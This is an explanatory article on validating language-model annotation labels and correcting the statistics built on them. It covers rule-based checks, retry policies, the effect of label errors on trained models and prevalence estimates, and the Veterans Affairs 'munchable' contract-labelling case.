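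A ten-stage validator then checks the answer. It changes unlisted values to "unknown", and stages six to eight remove every unnamed prop and everything marked as not visible. The model can't override these removals. If the model marks an item's visibility as uncertain, the validator keeps the item, which is the opposite of the preference in the medical study.

Microsoft reports that the prompt handled most cases and the validator caught the remaining 5–10%. But the validator relies on a visibility mark that the model wrote, so if the model hallucinates a sword and marks it as visible, the sword stays. The rule checks whether two fields are consistent, so it catches only items that the model lists but marks as not visible.

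The post proposes a template for comparing the labels with human ones but gives no results from it. It reports that the average similarity between search queries and catalogue results rose from 0.50 to 0.61 with the added labels. The higher similarity could improve search, but it doesn't show how many labels were correct.

### Rules that rank instead of reject

A rule can also express a preference. Halo, a system for answering questions about long documents, generates an answer from each of several passages and ranks them by constraints that the user supplies. Chunduri, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, give the example of a financial analyst who wants "diluted" earnings per share and not "basic", a different version of the same figure. The score of an answer *r* is:

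score(*r*) = (sum of its similarities to the positive constraints) − (sum of its similarities to the negative constraints)

Suppose one answer has a similarity of 0.8 to "diluted" and 0.6 to "basic", and another has the reverse. Their scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so the first ranks higher. An imperfect constraint can push a good answer down the ranking, but it doesn't automatically discard it. The system still returns an answer even if every candidate is wrong.

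Chunduri and colleagues report that this ranking improves accuracy by up to 8% over ranking by the model's confidence. The figure comes from a test of 100 questions about company filings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66% without domain knowledge and 74% with the full system, which also used the analyst's knowledge to select passages. Adding only the ranking constraints raised accuracy to 71%, a gain of five questions.

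The comparison may not have involved confidence, because according to the experiment's description, the baseline for closed models such as Claude kept the passages in the order the search had selected them. The researchers also wrote the constraints after inspecting the evidence for each question, so they knew which figures the model might confuse. A team writing rules for future tickets cannot inspect the evidence first.

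The open model Qwen3-30B scored 57% without domain knowledge and 50% with constraints unrelated to the documents. Halo switches the constraints off if they give all the answers similar scores, which brought the result back to 57%.

### Small losses add up

Pipelines usually apply several rules at once. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,623 checks for 2,087 prompts from developers, or about six per prompt. If a label must pass six rules and each independently rejects 2% of correct labels, the pipeline loses 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, of its correct labels.

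*SPADE* (2024) describes a system that chooses such checks to catch as many bad outputs as possible while limiting both the number of checks and the good outputs they reject. A support desk can do something similar by removing one rule at a time and counting how many more errors and correct labels pass on a gold-labelled sample. A rule that catches only errors already caught by another rule may just be adding false rejections.

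Rules that look for specific words work best when the values are short and predictable. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested exact word matching on product details that a language model had filled in at Amazon. For short values such as a colour, the precision of the flags was 5% above the target that experts had set. For long free text, it was 23% of the target, so a much larger share of the flags were false alarms.

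Some false alarms involve common sense. The model gave "walking" as the recommended use for a pair of sandals, and human annotators accepted it. The automatic check flagged it because the product listing didn't mention walking.

Format rules can also reject accurate values. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) required every identifier to start with a letter. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which was accurate but invalid because it began with a digit.

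### People and cases that the rules don't expect

A rule's false rejections may fall mostly on one group. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, long used rules that checked whether the diagnosis and procedure on a claim were consistent with the patient's recorded sex. Such rules can catch a mistyped code, but they also reject a valid claim for prostate treatment from a transgender woman whose record lists her as female.

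In *Instructions Regarding the Processing of Inpatient Claims for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2010), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, acknowledged that its systems had incorrectly returned claims for transgender and intersex patients. For outpatient claims, it told hospitals to add a code that bypassed the sex-related rules. CMS did not switch off the sex conflict rule in one of its claim-checking programs until October 2024, according to IMO Health's *FY 2025 Final IPPS Rule*.

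These rules checked hospital claims, not labels from language models, but the same thing could happen in a labelling pipeline. If these patients' claims make up 0.5% of the total and a rule rejects all of them but no others, its overall false rejection rate is only 0.5%. A team would have to break the results down by group to notice the problem.

Writing style can have a similar effect. The cancellation rule would work better for customers who write "cancel my plan" than for those who hint at leaving or write in another language. Mahbub and colleagues expect other medical sites would need to adapt their phrase lists to local ways of writing notes.

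Rules also go out of date. A list of drug names will reject a new drug until someone adds it, and the cancellation rule will miss requests to "end my membership" if the company renames its plans. A sudden rise in rejections can reveal such a change. Microsoft similarly tracks how often each field comes back as "unknown" to find fields that the model has trouble with.

### Retrying until the label passes

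When a rule rejects a label, many pipelines ask the model to try again. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a careful version of this for data from physics papers. Software fixes formatting errors itself. If a number is out of range or two lists have different lengths, the software sends only the affected field back to the model, with an explanation of the rule.

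Such feedback can help when the rule identifies the mistake, as with a misplaced decimal point, but it is less useful when the rule only shows that something is wrong. For example, if the cancellation rule rejects "cancellation" for the message "It happened again", the model may return "outage" next. Without a rule for outages, that label passes even though the message doesn't support it any better.

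Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for choosing among repeated attempts with an imperfect checker. It also applies to a pipeline that stops at the first accepted label. As with the LLM judge, each independent attempt is right with probability *p*, and the rule accepts right labels with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. One attempt therefore produces an accepted label with probability *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. After up to *N* attempts, the chance that the pipeline has accepted a right label is:

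(*pa* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first part, *pa*/*s*, is the share of accepted labels that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second part is the chance that the rule has accepted anything, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. More attempts therefore produce more accepted labels for that ticket but don't make them more reliable.

Across a mix of tickets, retrying can even raise the residual error rate, the share of wrong labels among those that pass. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on 800 clear tickets and 10% of the time on 200 hard ones. The rule accepts 95% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones:

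| Policy | Accepted labels | Wrong labels among them | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 851 | 110 | 12.9% |
| Retry until accepted | 1,000 | 187 | 18.7% |

Retrying adds 149 labels, of which 77 are wrong, but the dashboard would show that every ticket now passes the rule. Most of the tickets that fail on the first attempt are hard, and the model is usually wrong on hard tickets.

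Retrying can also replace a correct label that the rule wrongly rejected. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, shows when a retry is worthwhile. If it repairs a share *R* of the wrong labels and damages a share *D* of the right ones, then the share of rejected labels that are really wrong must be greater than:

*D* / (*R* + *D*)

With *R* = 30% and *D* = 20%, retrying repairs more labels than it damages only if more than 40% of the rejected labels are wrong. If 30 out of 100 are wrong, retrying repairs 9 labels and damages 14.

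*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends limiting the number of retries and recording failed calls, badly formatted replies and unclear judgements separately. For the support desk, that could mean retrying freely when a reply is not valid JSON, but only once when a label breaks a domain rule. If the second label also fails, the desk labels the ticket "cannot tell". If it passes, the desk can record both labels and include some of these tickets in its regular checks against gold labels.

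## What do the remaining errors do to models and statistics built on the labels?

A label can pass every check and still be wrong. The support desk may then count it in a monthly report or use it to train another model. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, distinguish random errors, which vary unpredictably from text to text, from systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. Suppose two pipelines each mislabel 60 of the same 1,000 tickets. One makes mistakes at random, at the same rate in every category. The other gets everything right except for 60 failed payments, which it labels as cancellations:

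| Label | Correct count | Count with random errors | Count with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 600 | 576 | 540 |
| Outage | 300 | 303 | 300 |
| Cancellation | 100 | 121 | 160 |

Both pipelines are 94% accurate, but one overcounts cancellations by 21% and the other by 60%. Even random errors inflate the count of a small category, because it gains more tickets from the large categories than it loses to them.

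Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. Fang and colleagues simulated a study of whether students with more specific goals perform better. Adding one point to every specificity score left the estimated slope at 0.49, close to the true 0.50. Random errors in the scores made the relationship look much weaker, with a slope of 0.29.

### Training a routing model on wrong labels

A model trained on the labels can often learn the right pattern despite random errors, because the correct labels are consistent and the errors are not. Systematic errors are also consistent, so the model can learn to repeat them.

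Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this at Intel with Laya, a small model that picks an option, such as the department for a ticket, without writing any text. They trained it on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled, then tested it on 1,065 others. In some runs, they replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones. The replacement was either a random option or the one that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right answer:

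| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Change in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

At a 20% error rate, confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was about as useful as 1,100 clean examples with random errors, but only about 455 with confusable errors. These estimates are rough because they come from a curve fitted to a few runs. Errors may also do more damage in smaller datasets, since 20% random errors lowered performance by 5.6 points when the researchers used half the examples.

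The change at 10% was too small to detect, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the result doesn't show that such errors are harmless. Each test with wrong labels was a single training run. Confusable errors were worse, possibly because they were more plausible or because they were more concentrated on one wrong option, and the experiment can't separate these two reasons. A test that always swapped a label for the same unrelated one would help, but Khan and Misri didn't run it.

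Wrong labels also changed the model's confidence. With the original labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. With 20% random errors in the labels, its average confidence was 12.3 points lower than its accuracy. A desk that sends low-confidence tickets to staff would then send many that the model had labelled correctly. Part of the change in confidence may come from the final calibration step, which used some of the wrong labels.

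All the text was synthetic, and the same generator produced the training and test messages. Real customers write less predictably, so the accuracy and the losses will probably differ on live tickets.

### What a second opinion leaves behind

The original labels had already passed a check. The language model first wrote a message to fit a chosen label. The same model then picked a label for the message from the options, without being told which one was intended, and the software kept the example only if the two labels matched.

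This removes many slips, such as a message that accidentally describes the wrong problem, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes in both passes. If the model treats declined cards as outages, it will write declined-card messages for "outage" and choose "outage" again when it reads them. The filter therefore tends to remove random errors and keep systematic ones, which did more damage in the experiment.

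The accuracy score can't reveal such errors either, because the test labels came from the same process. If a model learned to label declined cards as outages, those answers would count as correct.

Khan and Misri therefore used a model from another family to label the test messages. Its labels differed from the existing ones on 37 messages, or 3.5%. If all 37 existing labels were wrong and the training set had the same error rate, the results above suggest a drop of about 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 for confusable ones. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since the second model can make its own mistakes and share some of the first model's.

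### Missed names and invented names

Checks on quotes and labels mostly cover what a model has returned and reveal little about what it has left out. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) measured both incorrect labels and omissions when language models marked names in text. They produced three sets of labels for each of four datasets, using different models and prompts.

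Missed names outnumbered invented ones in seven of the twelve sets, but the balance varied greatly. Invented names made up 64% of the errors on Wikipedia text with one prompt, while missed chemicals and diseases made up 63% of the errors on medical abstracts with another. A grounding check could remove some of the invented names, but it can't find missed ones because they have no quote to check.

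Both kinds of error carry over to a smaller model trained on the labels. In one comparison, models trained on clean labels scored 9 to 17 F1 points higher than those trained on the language models' labels.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to recover some of that loss by ignoring suspect labels during training. If the small model disagrees with a word's label and its confidence is below a threshold, the word doesn't count in that training step. One version does this only for words labelled as ordinary text, which may be missed names. Others do it for words labelled as names, which may be invented or have the wrong type. These are the average F1 scores for one small model, DistilBERT:

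| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best version for the dataset | All suspect labels ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 69.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| News | 73.7 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| OntoNotes, a mixed collection | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia | 62.2 | 63.5 | 62.4 |

The best versions gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, a small part of the gain that clean labels would give. The largest gain for any one set of labels was 4.6 points, on the Wikipedia labels with many invented names. Ignoring every suspect label at once usually made the model worse, apparently because this also discarded too many correct labels.

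The gains also assume that a team knows which kind of error is most common, since that determines which version to choose. When this is unclear, Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the version for missed names, which would have gained an average of about 0.7 points across all four datasets. Checking a sample of labels by hand would show which errors are most common, but the sample must include texts where the model found nothing.

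The study doesn't show whether a missed name does more harm than an invented one, because it didn't vary the two separately while keeping the total number of errors the same.

### Near the boundary or far from it

Accuracy counts all wrong labels equally, but some are worse than others. If the desk rates urgency from 1 to 4, rating a 3 as a 2 is usually less serious than rating a 4 as a 1. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, call an error of one level "boundary ambiguity" and an error of two or more levels "conceptual misidentification".

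Suppose two pipelines each rate 20% of tickets too low. The first pipeline's errors are all one level, which lowers the average rating by 0.2. The second's are all three levels, which lowers it by 0.6. But small errors can matter just as much when a rule uses a cutoff. If only tickets rated 4 get an immediate response, an urgent ticket rated 3 will wait just like one rated 1.

Xu and colleagues also try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors caused by the model. They have people label some of the same items and compare how often the people and the model make each type of error. If people err at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, they attribute this much of the model's error to the task:

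*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four educational tasks, such as rating how well a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 made fewer errors overall, but the error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models mainly reduce their own errors and can't remove the task's ambiguity.

The formula partly guarantees that result. If people are wrong 10% of the time and the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever caused the errors. The human error rates are also uncertain because they come from two annotators who labelled 40 items per task. Distinguishing small errors from large ones is useful without the formula, and a desk can do it by recording how many levels off each wrong rating is.

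### When 2% looks like 5%

Wrong labels distort counts most when the category is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 tickets are cancellations, and the pipeline finds 90% of them (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly excludes 97% of the other tickets (its specificity).

| | Labelled "cancellation" | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other tickets | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
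| All tickets | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The pipeline labels 4.7% of tickets as cancellations, more than twice the true share, and only 180 of those 474 labels (38%) are correct. Yet it correctly decides whether a ticket is a cancellation 96.9% of the time. As with the clickbait ads, this happens because there are 49 other tickets for every cancellation.

If the error rates are known, the desk can work back to the true share. Let *π* be that share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The reported share *p* is made up of the cancellations that the pipeline finds and the other tickets that it mislabels:

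*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)

Collecting the terms with *π* gives:

*p* = (1 − *Sp*) + *π*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

and therefore:

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87, or 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation for medical tests. The method corrects the total but doesn't show which 294 tickets have the wrong label.

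Error rates also affect comparisons over time. If the true share of cancellations doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported share would rise from 4.7% to 6.5%, an increase of only 37%. If cancellations stayed at 2% but specificity fell to 95%, perhaps because customers had started to write about a new product, the reported share would rise to 6.7%, slightly more than if cancellations had doubled.

### Error rates are estimates too

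The desk has to estimate the error rates from gold labels, and for a rare category the corrected share is very sensitive to the estimated specificity. An estimate from 200 tickets that aren't cancellations has a standard error of about 1.2 points. An estimate of 96% instead of 97% would give a corrected share of 0.9%, and an estimate of 98% would give 3.1%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example with similar error rates. Its language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 non-matching pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1% to 9%, so the researchers included this uncertainty in their final intervals, as any user of the correction should.

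The formula also fails when a pipeline never returns the label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in one set of conversations. No correction based on its flags could distinguish a set with no defects from one where the judge had missed them all.

Error rates can also mislead if they are measured on texts unlike the ones being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a sample chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates if the labeller does worse on certain content, such as risky posts that reach many people. At the support desk, error rates measured on short, clear tickets would not correct the counts for long, angry ones.

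### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM hacking" to mean a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term covers honest choices as well as statistical manipulation.

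They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. With labels from GPT-4o, the best model overall:

- 26% of the hypotheses with no significant difference under human labels gained one.
- 32% of the significant differences disappeared.
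- 4% of the significant differences changed direction.

The overall risk, averaged across the two kinds of hypothesis, was 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, close to the 53% for completely random labels.

These figures use the human result as the truth, although it comes from a limited sample. If human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the comparison counts as an error even though the evidence is almost the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it, so borderline cases don't explain all of them. The models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

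High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with a weighted F1 of 96% still led to them in 16% of cases. For several models and tasks, the model's errors did more harm than the same amount of random error, as one would expect if those errors were systematic. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk of wrong conclusions.

A dishonest researcher could exploit these differences. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. This makes it harder to select a convenient result, but the labels can still be wrong.

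### Correcting a total with expert labels

A sample of gold labels can correct a statistic without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the formula for one such method, prediction-powered inference. For the share of cancellations, it is:

estimate = *λ* × (pipeline's share in the unchecked tickets) + (experts' share in the sample) − *λ* × (pipeline's share in the sample)

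Suppose experts label 1,000 random tickets from the 10,000 and find that 2.5% are cancellations, while the pipeline labels 5.2% of the same sample and 4.7% of the rest as cancellations. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.7 + 2.5 − 5.2, or 2.0%. It is lower than the experts' 2.5% because the pipeline's higher rate in the sample means the sample probably contains more cancellations than usual, and the formula adjusts for that.

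The value of *λ* sets how much weight the pipeline's labels get. Any fixed value gives the right answer on average if the sample is random, but some values give much noisier estimates. For this pipeline, the standard errors with 1,000 gold labels would be:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.44 points |
| Correction with *λ* = 1 | 0.60 points |
| Correction with the best *λ*, about 0.34 | 0.37 points |

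Giving the pipeline's labels full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring them, because most of its "cancellation" labels are wrong. With the best weight, combining them with the 1,000 gold labels makes the estimate about as precise as one from 1,400 gold labels alone. The gain would be larger with a more accurate pipeline.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, uses a related correction for each text. A small model first learns to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other information. Each text then gets this value:

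*ỹ* = *g* + (*R* / *π*ₛ)(*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the prediction, *Y* is the gold label, and *πₛ* is the probability that the text was chosen for an expert. *R* is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. In the example, a ticket labelled "cancellation" has a 38% chance of being a cancellation, so it counts as 0.38 if nobody checks it. If one ticket in ten goes to an expert, a checked ticket counts as 0.38 + 10 × 0.62 = 6.58 if it is a cancellation and 0.38 − 10 × 0.38 = −3.42 if it isn't. These values aren't meaningful as individual labels, but they average 0.38, and a regression can use them to compare groups.

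Egami and colleagues tested how well this estimated the share of each category, using 100 gold labels for datasets of about 500 texts. The labels came from an older open model, flan-ul2. Each cell gives the typical error in points, then how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value:

| Dataset | Model labels alone | 100 gold labels alone | Both, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
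| Misinformation | 9.2; 0.6% | 5.0; 94.8% | 4.3; 96.2% |
| Emotion | 2.9; 67.2% | 3.7; 94.2% | 3.2; 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 34.9; 0% | 5.0; 94.8% | 4.9; 94.8% |

The correction made the intervals reliable in all three cases. For toxicity, where the model was right 57% of the time, it was only slightly better than using gold labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but a third of their intervals missed the true value, and a researcher without gold labels could not have detected this.

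### How many expert labels are enough?

The 100 labels in that test would not be enough for every task. A random sample of 100 support tickets would contain about two cancellations, too few to estimate their share precisely. To estimate that 2% share to within half a percentage point, the desk would need about 3,000 gold labels if it used only those, or about 2,000 if it also used the best correction and a very large pool of pipeline labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers software for this kind of planning.

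Baumann and colleagues are less positive about corrections than Egami and colleagues. With 100 expert labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10%. A correction that selects texts for expert labeling based partly on the model's confidence brought them down to the intended 5%. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 expert labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

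Egami and colleagues mostly measured how close an estimate came to the true value, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether a difference reached significance. The theory behind the corrections relies on large samples. A team could calculate the result with the correction and with the gold labels alone. If the correction barely narrows the interval, the result from the gold labels alone is simpler to explain.

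Tickets from the same thread also provide less information than tickets from different threads, because their messages resemble one another. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, found 65 significant associations in 202 conversations with language models when treating every turn as independent. Thirty were no longer significant after accounting for correlation between turns. One person supplied 79% of that data, and the problem was small or absent in three public collections. Sampling whole threads and calculating uncertainty by thread avoids this problem.

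### How filtering breaks the correction

These corrections depend on how a team chooses texts for the experts to label. Design-based supervised learning requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The basic form of prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the texts that the final statistic covers.

Filtering can easily violate this. Suppose the desk's checks discard 1,000 of the 10,000 tickets, including 80 of the 200 cancellations, because those 80 customers only hinted at leaving. If experts sample from the remaining 9,000 tickets, even a perfect correction will give 120/9,000, or 1.3%, instead of 2%. Labeling more of those 9,000 tickets will make the estimate look more precise but won't remove the error.

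If experts label only the tickets that fail a check, their sample can't be used to estimate the residual error rate, because a wrong label that passes has no chance of selection. The confusable pairs that contrastive filtering sends to experts are also unsuitable for estimating a total, unless every ticket has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

The simplest solution is to draw the expert sample before any filtering. A team can still sample difficult tickets at a higher rate if it records each ticket's probability of selection. For example, the desk could send experts 10% of the accepted tickets and 50% of the discarded ones. On average, the experts would find 12 cancellations in the first group and 40 in the second. Each of the 12 represents ten tickets and each of the 40 represents two, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 + 40 × 2 = 200, or 2% of all tickets.

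## When can a label trigger an action without human review?

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, used a language model to label contracts that the department might cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, and had no experience in health care or government. He wrote the tool on 18 March, the day after he started. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its findings that June.

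The tool made two requests per contract. The first extracted details such as the vendor and total value. The second decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the department could do without it. Both requests contained only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one the department was already paying for.

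The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

The prompt, which ProPublica printed at length, defined a contract as munchable if it was "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or if employees could easily do the work. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices on both grounds. The prompt exempted compliance audits, but the model flagged many of them. The prompt also listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable and "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as not munchable, although managing healthcare technology usually includes maintaining that equipment.

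One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" in every field and still labelled the contract "munchable", because it had no evidence that the service was essential. The extraction request allowed "Not found" as an answer, but the printed criteria for the label offered only "munchable", "not munchable" and, for contract modifications, "N/A".

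### What human review followed?

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. He said department staff had later corrected the wrong values, and that nobody had terminated a contract "without human review". The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the experts responsible for each contract.

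ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The labels may not have caused these cancellations, because officials might have chosen the same contracts without them. The count doesn't show how many useful contracts the reviewers saved from cancellation.

The most detailed evidence about the reviews comes from the weeks before Lavingia arrived. Staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a commentary on a later report by the department's inspector general, officials received 1,049 contract actions on 21 February 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back.

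Several offices shared that work, but one person doing it alone would have had about 38 seconds per contract. Some offices didn't finish, and one official told the inspector general that the order was to go ahead with the terminations regardless. Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the inspector general nevertheless found that the reviews generally complied with the rules for ending contracts. Reviewers could evidently comply without spending much time on each contract.

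In a letter that the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) published, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote that the use of AI had cut out meaningful input from experts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had said in March that those experts could stop a cancellation. A record of each decision, with the label, the reviewer's reason and the time spent, would largely settle whether the experts had meaningful input.

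### Which remedies could have helped?

The published errors suggest different fixes. These are judgements based on how the remedies work, not results from running the tool again:

| Error | What could have caught it | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| $34 million for a $35,000 contract | A domain rule that compares the value with the public spending database | A contract whose database entry is out of date |
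| "Munchable" with every field "not found" | A rule that changes such labels to "cannot tell" | A contract with only the vendor's name filled in |
| A decision based on the first few pages | A search of the whole contract for the services it covers | A passage that the search misses |
| Audits flagged despite the exemption | An LLM judge that receives the list of exemptions | A mistake that the judge shares |
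| Internet service flagged as unnecessary | A definition of essential support, written by hospital staff | A service that the staff forgot to include |

A fixed output format would have caught none of these errors, because "munchable" was a permitted label and $34 million is a valid number. Searching each contract for the amount would have caught invented figures, but not figures the model had copied from the wrong place, which ProPublica also found. Even counting the most common values would have revealed a problem, since a thousand contracts are unlikely to cost exactly the same.

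Lavingia could also have run a contrastive test by removing the service description from a few contracts and labelling them again. If the model still returned "munchable", he would have known that it treated missing information as a reason to cancel. The ceiling lift contract was such a test by accident, but the tool had no step to flag the result to anyone.

### What two checks leave behind

Suppose a pipeline produces 100,000 labels, of which 8% are ungrounded. A grounding check catches 85.7% of the ungrounded labels, the same rate as the best scorer in the test on asylum decisions, and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. A team may then add a second check with the same rates. All these inputs are assumptions, and the 1% is somewhat optimistic, since the asylum results imply about 1.7%.

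| Checks | Ungrounded labels left | Good labels left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 92,000 | 8.00% |
| One | 1,144 | 91,080 | 1.24% |
| Two, with independent errors | 164 | 90,169 | 0.18% |
| Two, with identical errors | 1,144 | 91,080 | 1.24% |

The added check removes almost 1,000 bad labels or none, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the existing check. Real checks probably fall in between, as the panel of nine judges did. The new check's catch rate should therefore be measured on errors that the existing check missed. If it catches only 40% of those, 686 ungrounded labels remain and the residual error rate is about 0.76%.

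The calculation also leaves out ordinary misclassification, which matters for an automated action too. If 2,000 of the 92,000 grounded labels are wrong because the model misread the text, and the grounding check passes them at the same rate as other grounded labels, the residual error rate after one check rises from 1.24% to 3.4%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the effects of the four remedies overlap. A team could test all 16 on/off combinations with eight labelling runs, because it can apply the output checks to stored labels afterwards. It would need gold labels for a few thousand texts, which is probably the main obstacle.

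### Auditing what passed and what didn't

A team can measure the end result without knowing how the checks interact. It draws one random sample from the accepted labels and another from the rejected ones, and has experts label both. The accepted sample gives the residual error rate, and the rejected sample gives the share of rejections that were mistakes. With one check, the pipeline above rejects 7,776 labels, including 920 good ones, so a sample of 300 of them would contain about 35 good ones.

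A clean sample of accepted labels proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives a clean sample 5% of the time is:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Zero errors in 300 items is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or about 920 errors among the 92,224 labels that passed the check. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to check about 3,000 items and find no errors.

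A sample of 300 can still be useful. If the residual error rate is 1.24%, the sample will usually contain three or four errors and has only a 2% chance of containing none. If the rate is 0.18%, the chance of finding none is 58%. So a sample with no errors is decent evidence that the added check reduces errors, but a sample with one error would leave this fairly uncertain.

The average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 2% of the accepted labels belong to messages in Spanish, and a fifth of those labels are wrong. That would be 369 errors, nearly a third of the 1,144 that remain after one check. But a random sample of 300 would contain only about six Spanish messages, and even if all six labels were correct, the error rate for Spanish messages could still be 39%. The team has to sample such groups separately, and choose them before seeing the results.

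Auditing the actions that labels trigger requires an accurate record of what the organisation did. In July 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that it had terminated, or was terminating, 1,667 contracts. Bureaucracy Times reports that the inspector general found the true number was 366. Most of the others were orders that had ended normally. Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine of the *New York Times* describe one "terminated" contract that belonged to a hospital chaplain who had died. Records like these make it very hard to work out how often a "munchable" label led to a wrong cancellation.

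### How sure is sure enough?

Whether a residual error rate is acceptable depends on what the label sets off. Let *p* be the probability that a label is right, *F* the cost of acting on a wrong label, and *M* the cost of failing to act on a right one. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not acting costs *pM*. Acting is therefore better when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This rule has the same form as the earlier one for when a model should guess. At the support desk, sending a ticket to the wrong department might be about as bad as leaving it unsorted, so any label more than 50% likely to be right is worth using. Closing the account of a customer who wanted to stay might be 20 times as bad as a delay for one who wanted to leave. The desk should then close accounts automatically only when *p* is above 20/21, or 95.2%.

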